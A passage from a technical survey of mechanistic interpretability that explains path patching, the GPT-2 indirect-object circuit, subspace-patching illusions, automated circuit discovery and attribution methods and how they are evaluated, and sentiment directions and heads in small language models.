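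In the example, it falls by 2.0. Patching the path from A straight to the logits lowers it by 1.0. If A worked only through B, patching this direct path would have no effect. In real models, the effects of separate paths need not add up. Holding the other heads fixed blocks paths through them, but the MLP blocks between A and B still recompute, so a "direct" path may pass through an MLP block.

Applying the same steps to B's keys and values can show whether A influences where B attends or what B copies. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the technique into a general way to state and test claims about which parts of a model produce a behaviour.

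Researchers still use patching on newer models. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) studied how Qwen3-1.7B continues "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". The corrupted prompt has "bike" instead of "sister", which makes "them" less likely. Heads 12 and 13 of layer 23 had the strongest effect on the answer. Changing their queries had no effect, but changing their keys or values at the word "sister" made "them" much less likely. Patching the paths into those values showed that heads in layers 15 to 21 feed them, and head 9 of layer 17 had the strongest effect. Dang and colleagues measured probability, so they could have missed heads that make the answer less likely.

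### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The classic example of path patching is Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of the sentences about Mary and John. The task is to name the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. They generated sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that carry out something close to this:

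| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
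| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are off |

They worked backwards from the answer. After path patching had identified the name movers, they patched the paths into those heads' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). These heads attend mainly to the second "John". Without their signal, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values then identified the duplicate token and induction heads, and patching the paths into the induction heads' keys identified the previous token heads.

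The S-inhibition heads could be signalling "avoid the name John" or "avoid the name in this position". To separate these, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with different names, a different name order, or both. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
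| Random name signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed name signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals affect the model's output, but the position signal has the larger effect. Reversing the position signal alone makes the model give the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one, while reversing the name signal alone only halves the logit difference. The heads therefore pass on information partly as a location, without copying the word itself.

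Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole:

- **Faithfulness.** They kept the circuit's heads and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit retained 87% of the model's logit difference.
- **Completeness.** They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether both changed equally. The results were close for random sets and whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit omits something important.
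- **Minimality.** For every head, they found a situation in which removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

The faithfulness test was not enough to choose between circuits. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's score but did worse on completeness. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only after switching off all three name mover heads, which lowered the logit difference by just 5%.

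If GPT-2 small relies on detecting a repeated name, as the circuit implies, repeating the right name should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses made the model rank the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

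The largest gap in the account is the MLP blocks, whose contribution the circuit doesn't explain. The model can do the task with any single block turned off except the first, but it fails when all the later ones are off together. The task is still a common test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong.

### From location to function

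Patching located the induction heads in this circuit, but their function was unexpected. Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence by predicting "B" after "A" when "A B" appeared earlier. Here, their output passes the position of the first "John" to later heads. Relying on the usual label would have led to a wrong description of their role, and a patching score alone wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

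A patching result also applies only to the kind of prompts tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining evidence that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, that a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and that the effect carries over to new examples.

### Patching a direction can open an unused route

A component's activation contains many kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in it. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $a$ the current activation and $a'$ the activation from the other input, the patched activation is

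$$a + \bigl((a' - a)\cdot v\bigr)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace of activations can change a model's output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it equals $x$. The first value has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero.

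For inputs of 1 and 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching from 5 into 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the difference in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second one, and leaves the third value, which carries the number in normal runs, unchanged. The result therefore only seems to show where the network stores its input.

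This can easily happen in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, each block turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of "Mary" and "John", and trained single directions until patching along them shifted the answer towards the wrong name. They compared the layer 8 MLP block, which isn't part of the circuit, with the residual stream after layer 8.

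| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, yet patching one direction within it appeared to control almost half of the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal, which supports the claim that the model uses it.

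### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks spread information across many numbers. They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it also rejects the toy network's third value, which carries the number. In their calculation, patching along the remaining part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

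That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also gives 5 when rescaled, so the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network. The results from GPT-2 are better evidence than this toy case, where Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial because rotating the hidden values would swap the directions' roles.

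Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP result too weak to count as a finding, because the patch changed only 4.2% of answers. The logit measure can show a fall of about 50% when the probability of the correct name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because three such components together could change the answer.

Despite their disagreement, neither group thinks this MLP block holds the position signal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching in the MLP changed about 4% of answers, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They also found the signal spread across the heads of layer 8. Patching a trained direction in head 8.6 alone changed no answers, and patching one that covered both 8.6 and 8.10 changed fewer than 20%, although both heads belong to the circuit.

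Other interventions can also put a model into states it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that patching with average differences, sparse autoencoders or trained directions moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some of this shift may be harmless because it lies in dimensions that later components ignore. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that interactions distort patching estimates more when the clean and patched activations are further apart.

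The *reward-lens* software (2026) checks for unusual patched activations. It measures how far each one lies from the component's usual activations, relative to their normal variation, and flags distances above 2. It treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs. A suitable threshold depends on the number of dimensions, because this kind of distance grows with it. For normally distributed activations with 768 independent dimensions, a typical distance is about 28, so without rescaling the check would flag almost everything.

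## Finding whole circuits automatically, and how stable they are

Wang and colleagues found the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John by hand, choosing each patching experiment based on the results of the previous one. Automatic methods instead test or score every connection in the model and keep the few that account for its behaviour on a task.

### Counting the connections

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so it has a direct connection, or edge, to every later component. Each attention head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input has an edge from every earlier source. For GPT-2 small, this gives

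$$\underbrace{31{,}320}_{\text{into heads}} + \underbrace{1{,}014}_{\text{into MLP blocks}} + \underbrace{157}_{\text{into the logits}} = 32{,}491 \text{ edges}$$

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, estimate that exact patching takes two forward passes per edge and prompt. With 1,000 prompts, that is about 65 million passes for one task on a small model from 2019. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, has about 1.6 million edges by the same count. Each pass also takes roughly 65 times as much computation, so the whole job takes about 3,000 times as much.

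Patching heads takes less compute than patching edges, but it is still slow. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) reports that patching the heads for one token position took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, so a 100-token chain of reasoning would take about 50 minutes. Patching one head at a time also had no meaningful effect on the answer, so the researchers had to patch heads in groups.

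### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts from the full model and removes edges:

1. Choose a set of prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$.
2. Begin at the output and work back towards the input, one component at a time.
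3. For each edge into the component, replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.
5. If the divergence rises by less than $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

ACDC doesn't restore edges it has removed, so it tests each edge in a model that has already lost many others. This helps when either of two heads is enough for the right answer, because ACDC removes the one it tests first and then keeps the other, which has become essential.

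But the circuit then depends on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results on one task. ACDC may also return only one of several circuits that would work. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (*Circuit explained*, 2026) found such redundancy by hand in a small transformer that combines symbolic rules, and chose to analyse one minimal sufficient circuit.

On the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the sentences about Mary and John, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, because removing a head that works against the right answer improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Sawant and Krejčí write that ACDC rediscovered the complete circuits for both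 tasks, which is too generous for the second.

ACDC also leaves the researcher to interpret each head, and it still has to run the model on the prompts for every edge it tests.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. If component $u$ writes $z_u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ on the corrupted one, the score of its edge to component $v$ is

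$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}$$

where $L$ is the measure of performance. GPT-2 small has 157 sources and 445 inputs, so 157 activation differences and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges. For each pair of prompts, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

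On two of three tasks, edge attribution patching (EAP) matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did. But EAP's scores were poor estimates of the effects measured by exact patching. On a task of completing Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues got better results by using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

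A simple function shows how the estimate can fail. Suppose the output is $\max(0, a-1)$ and patching changes $a$ from 0 to 3. The output rises from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. The function is flat at $a = 0$, so its gradient there is 0 and the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0. Taking the gradient at $a = 3$ instead gives 3 × 1 = 3, which is too large.

KL divergence causes the same problem for every edge. It has its minimum, zero, when the unpatched model is compared with itself, so its gradient there is also zero.

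### Averaging the gradient along the path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on blends of the two prompts' embeddings and averages the gradients:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L(\text{blend } k)}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}$$

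In the example, if $a$ moves steadily from 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest. The average is 2/3, so the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, the true effect. Hanna and colleagues used only five blends. Here, five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) give an average of 0.8 and an estimate of 2.4, which is too high but no longer zero.

They compared circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small. A circuit's faithfulness score was 0 if it did no better than the full model did on corrupted prompts, and 1 if it matched the full model on clean ones. On naming the country of a given capital, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every size. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low. On the sentences about Mary and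 John, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG was better at scoring the few edges that matter most, and those scores determine whether a small circuit works. Its estimates of the exact effects were no more accurate overall.

### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for how the gradient itself changes. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the estimate becomes

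$$\nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$$

where $M$ is the output score and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives. A technique called a Hessian-vector product computes the new term with one more backward pass, without building the whole matrix. For an output of $a^2$ and a change from 0 to 3, the gradient estimate is 0, but the second derivative is 2, and the correction gives ½ × 2 × 9 = 9, which is exact.

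For $\max(0, a-1)$, the second derivative at 0 is also zero, so a single correction doesn't help. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the change into equal steps and recalculates both terms at the start of each. With five steps, it uses the gradients at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, so the estimate is 0.6 × (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1.8.

The table gives their errors for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

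| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | Too slow |

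One step made the Pythia estimates much worse, because the change in activation was too large for a single correction. Factual recall stayed inaccurate whatever the method. At equal cost, five-step correction and integrated gradients tied on seven of nine smaller tasks, and the correction won the other two. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from following the path, which both methods do. (Here the integrated gradients are calculated separately for each head, which would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama. EAP-IG scores everything at once and is far cheaper.)

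The correction matters most for heads near the cut-off. Head 4.11, one of the previous-token heads in the circuit found by hand, ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching. One correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second-order term to flag doubtful scores. Correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

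### How researchers judge a circuit

Accurate scores for single edges don't guarantee a good circuit, since edges can interact. Researchers therefore test the whole circuit, usually for faithfulness, completeness and size. Completeness is the hardest to test. Wang and colleagues test it by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, but Hanna and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and that nobody knows which heads to remove.

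Some studies instead measure overlap with a circuit found by hand. That circuit may be wrong, and overlap predicts behaviour poorly. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category ("diamonds" are "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 for faithfulness on the capital task, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

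Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare methods on four tasks and several models. For each method they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plot faithfulness $f$ against the share of edges $k$. Two numbers summarise the curve:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, and higher is better. CMD measures how far the method's circuits are from matching the full model, including its mistakes, and 0 is best. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 with less than 10% of the edges and 1 (a perfect match) with more, its CPR is 0.9 and its CMD is 0.1. Leaving the negative name movers out of a circuit can raise its faithfulness above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

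The table shows CMD on two tasks. The last column measures how well each method separates a known circuit's edges from the other edges in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance).

| Method | GPT-2 small, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
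| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients for whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across the benchmark, but the slower version that blends activations did best on several tasks. Circuits made of whole components did worse, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges. The comparison did not include ACDC.

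Exact edge patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. It is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. It also measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges together.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well in a later competition on the same benchmark.

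### The same circuit with a different ablation

A faithfulness score also depends on how the experimenter disables everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit for Mary and John, which had scored 87% when Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads' outputs with averages. Disabling edges instead of heads raised the score, and with the circuit's own token positions the median was well over 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

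A circuit's score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many of the prompts.

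Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation also removes the information that the answer should be a name, so a circuit that passes this test must include the components that supply it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only needs the components that determine which name is correct.

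Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a tiny transformer built to calculate what share of the preceding tokens are "x". One edge carries only token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so patching from another prompt doesn't change what the edge carries, but zero ablation removes it. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with patched activations, so ACDC appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

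### The same method with different prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested whether a circuit stays the same when the data changes. They drew 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, a procedure called bootstrapping, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The mean index was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with a mean index of 0.799.

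Part of the instability comes from the model. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect varied between prompts, often by about half its average size. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the average effect.

Changing the method's settings could alter the circuit almost completely. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters, some circuits had an overlap of 0.07 to 0.09 with the median circuit. But many of these circuits were tiny and inaccurate. On the sentences about Mary and John, they had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts or more. The low overlap there partly reflects differences between inaccurate circuits, and doesn't show that accurate ones would differ as much.

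Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every circuit's stability, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index under bootstrapping is at least 0.8.

### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn resampling into a guarantee. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each prompt with probability $p$, and find a circuit from those that remain.
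2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Keep an edge if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits, after allowing for sampling error.
4. Rule out an edge if it is absent from more than a share $\tau$, and abstain on the rest, which also stay out of the circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, each decision to keep or rule out an edge would then be the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where

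$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. Raising $p$ to 0.9 extends the guarantee to five edits, but each run then uses only about a tenth of the prompts, which can make the underlying method less accurate.

Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with ordinary EAP-IG circuits on GPT-2 small, taking each at the size where it was most accurate. All of them reached 100% accuracy.

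| Task | EAP-IG, share of edges | Certified, share of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| Harder version of the same task | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.0% | 1.0% |

These are reductions of 58%, 38% and 75% (calculated before rounding). Many of the edges EAP-IG included were therefore not needed for correct answers, although accuracy is a looser test than matching the model's logits.

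The guarantee covers changes to the prompts, but not to the ablation or the scoring method. It also doesn't ensure that the circuit is correct, since a method that made the same mistake on every sample would pass. Anani and colleagues mention separate work that certifies a fixed circuit against small changes to the input, but so far only for small image models.

### Attribution graphs

All these circuits consist of heads and MLP blocks, each of which may have several unrelated functions. Researchers at Anthropic instead build circuits from features, using transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block's thousands of neurons with a few active features.

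Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace the MLP blocks with transcoders whose features can write to several later layers, and add an error term for whatever the transcoders miss. They then fix the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values in the original run. With these fixed, one feature's effect on the input of another is linear. For a path through one layer of heads, from feature $s$ at position $j$ to feature $t$ at position $i$, it is

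$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = z_s \sum_h a^{(h)}_{ij}\,\bigl(d_s W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}\bigr)\cdot e_t$$

where $z_s$ is the first feature's activation, $d_s$ is the direction it writes and $e_t$ is the direction the second feature reads. An attribution graph shows the strongest of these edges between the input tokens, the features and the predicted word.

The heads appear only inside the sum, so an edge doesn't identify which head carried the information. The method also takes the weights $a_{ij}$ as given, so if a head puts 0.88 of its attention on "not", the graph can show what moved from "not" to "good", but not why the head attended to "not".

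Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed both gaps in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Writing the residual stream at each position as a sum of features turns a head's attention score into a sum over pairs of features:

$$\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}} \approx \sum_{s,t} z_s z_t\,\frac{(d_s W_Q)\cdot(d_t W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $s$ runs over the features at the receiving position and $t$ over those at the source. If the score for "not" is 2, for example, 1.7 of it might come from a praise feature at "good" paired with a negation feature at "not". They also divide each edge among the heads that carry it. In a multiple-choice question, they found that attention to the right option came from a match between features for giving an answer and features marking that option as correct. The breakdown explains a score, but the attention weight also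 depends on the scores of all the other positions, because of the softmax.

### Use on production models

The largest models in the studies above that score heads and edges have 8 or 9 billion parameters. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied attribution graphs to a larger one, the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the Texas step affected the output.

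Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it doesn't establish a circuit for a whole task, which ACDC and EAP-IG are meant to find.

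## Sentiment and negation: what word scores and head experiments each found

Film reviews are a common test for word-scoring methods, and several studies have also traced sentiment through a model's heads and layers. The two sets of findings can therefore be compared on nearly the same task.

### Word scores on film reviews

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared integrated gradients, attention rollout and Kernel SHAP. Despite the title, the model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Integrated gradients gave high scores to words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", and the scores stayed similar across repeated runs. Rollout was fastest but put much of its weight on the classification token, punctuation and common words. SHAP found relevant words, but its scores were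 noisy and changed with the input format and the background data.

Kancharla rates integrated gradients highest for faithfulness, but judges it by inspecting whether the highlighted words plausibly influenced the prediction. This is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The ranking therefore shows which explanations looked most sensible, but not which ones matched DistilBERT's computation.

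Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested word scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They blanked out words at random, with higher-scored words more likely to be removed, and measured how much each model's predictions changed. An earlier version of this test favoured methods that give many words a high score. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18, so random scores did better on sufficiency. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method removed the same expected share of words.

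On SST-2, random scores beat both integrated gradients and attention on comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the top-scored words changes the prediction (0.312 against 0.304 and 0.296 in one model, 0.466 against 0.435 and 0.336 in the other). Both methods beat random scores in both models on sufficiency, which measures how well the top-scored words alone preserve the prediction.

Scores also depend on how the test removes words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that LIME and Kernel SHAP, which remove many words at a time, did better than removing one word at a time on a task of judging how two sentences relate. But Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 to 0.584 when the test replaced each removed word with a mask token.

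Different methods can also disagree about whether a word counts for or against a label. In *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which studies a classifier that detects dementia from transcripts, SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same sign to only 11 of the 20 words that integrated gradients ranked highest, and about 10 would match by chance.

Negation is especially hard for word scores because it depends on a combination of words. In a negative review containing the phrase "very little positive", Huang and Chan's method, which combines gradients with attention, marked the whole phrase, while the other methods in their study tended to mark "positive" or a neighbouring word. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) addresses this problem by scoring pairs of words and longer spans in BERT. Its gradient-based version computes a map of word pairs for each layer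 and then merges the maps into one, so the final scores don't separate the layers.

None of these scores shows which of DistilBERT's 72 heads responded to "wonderful", where the model combined "little" with "positive", or whether a head or an MLP block combined them.

### A direction for sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment in the residual stream. They used prompts of the form "I thought this movie was *adjective*, I *verb* it. Conclusion: This movie is", where the two missing words were both positive or both negative. The simplest of their five methods subtracts one average from another:

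$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{positive}}) - \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{negative}})$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at the adjective. The other methods were a linear probe, clustering, principal component analysis, and training a direction so that patching along it changed the answer. In GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. None had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction.

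Tigges and colleagues tested whether models use this direction by patching along it in Pythia-1.4b with activations from prompts of the opposite sentiment. The table shows how often this reversed the model's answer at the best layer for each method.

| Direction | Template reviews | Real film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by patching | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
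| Clustering | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

A direction learned from a few dozen adjectives had some effect on real reviews, and it worked best in the middle layers. The trained direction had by far the largest effect, but, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge, training can also find directions that act through routes the model doesn't normally use. The simpler methods were not optimised to change the answer, so their smaller effects are safer evidence.

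The same direction shows negation taking effect. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", GPT-2 small's activations at "fail" and "doubt" start on the negative side and become positive after a few layers. Across 27 examples, 78% to 100% of negated words changed sides between layers 1 and 10, depending on how the researchers found the direction.

Tigges and colleagues suspected that MLP blocks handle much of this. One neuron in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation. Heads 1.0, 3.10 and 3.11 and the MLP block in layer 2 contribute most to the difference between the neuron's responses to "I would not hesitate" and "I would always hesitate". Head 1.0 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word when that word is "not", but not when it is "always". The researchers call these examples anecdotal.

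### Nine sentiment heads in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that handle the template reviews, working backwards from the answer. They first identified four heads that each changed the logit difference between positive and negative words by at least 5%, then looked for heads that supplied information to those four. They found three more by lowering the thresholds.

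| Role | Heads | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|
| Read sentiment directly | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | From the last token to the adjective and verb |
| Read the words and the summary | 9.2 | From the last token to the adjective, the verb and the second "movie" |
| Read the summary | 8.5, 9.10 | From the last token mainly to the second "movie" |
| Write the summary | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | From the second "movie" to the adjective and verb |

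Some heads at the last token attend directly to "horrible" and "hated", while others use an intermediate step. Heads 7.1 and 7.5 collect sentiment from the adjective and verb and write it at the second occurrence of the neutral word "movie", where head 8.5 reads it. Patching the outputs of 7.1 and 7.5 along their paths through summary readers such as 8.5 changed the logit difference by 7% and 4%. The same experiment at positions other than "movie" had no such effect.

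These single-head effects are modest. Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and verb reversed 97% of answers and reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the sentiment direction at those positions reversed 58.3% of answers and reduced the logit difference by 54.8%. Most of the circuit's effect on the logit difference therefore passes through this one direction, but a substantial part does not.

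Heads 10.1 and 11.9 are also backup name movers in the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. "Sentiment reader" and "backup name mover" therefore describe only what a head does in a particular task.

### Sentiment stored at commas

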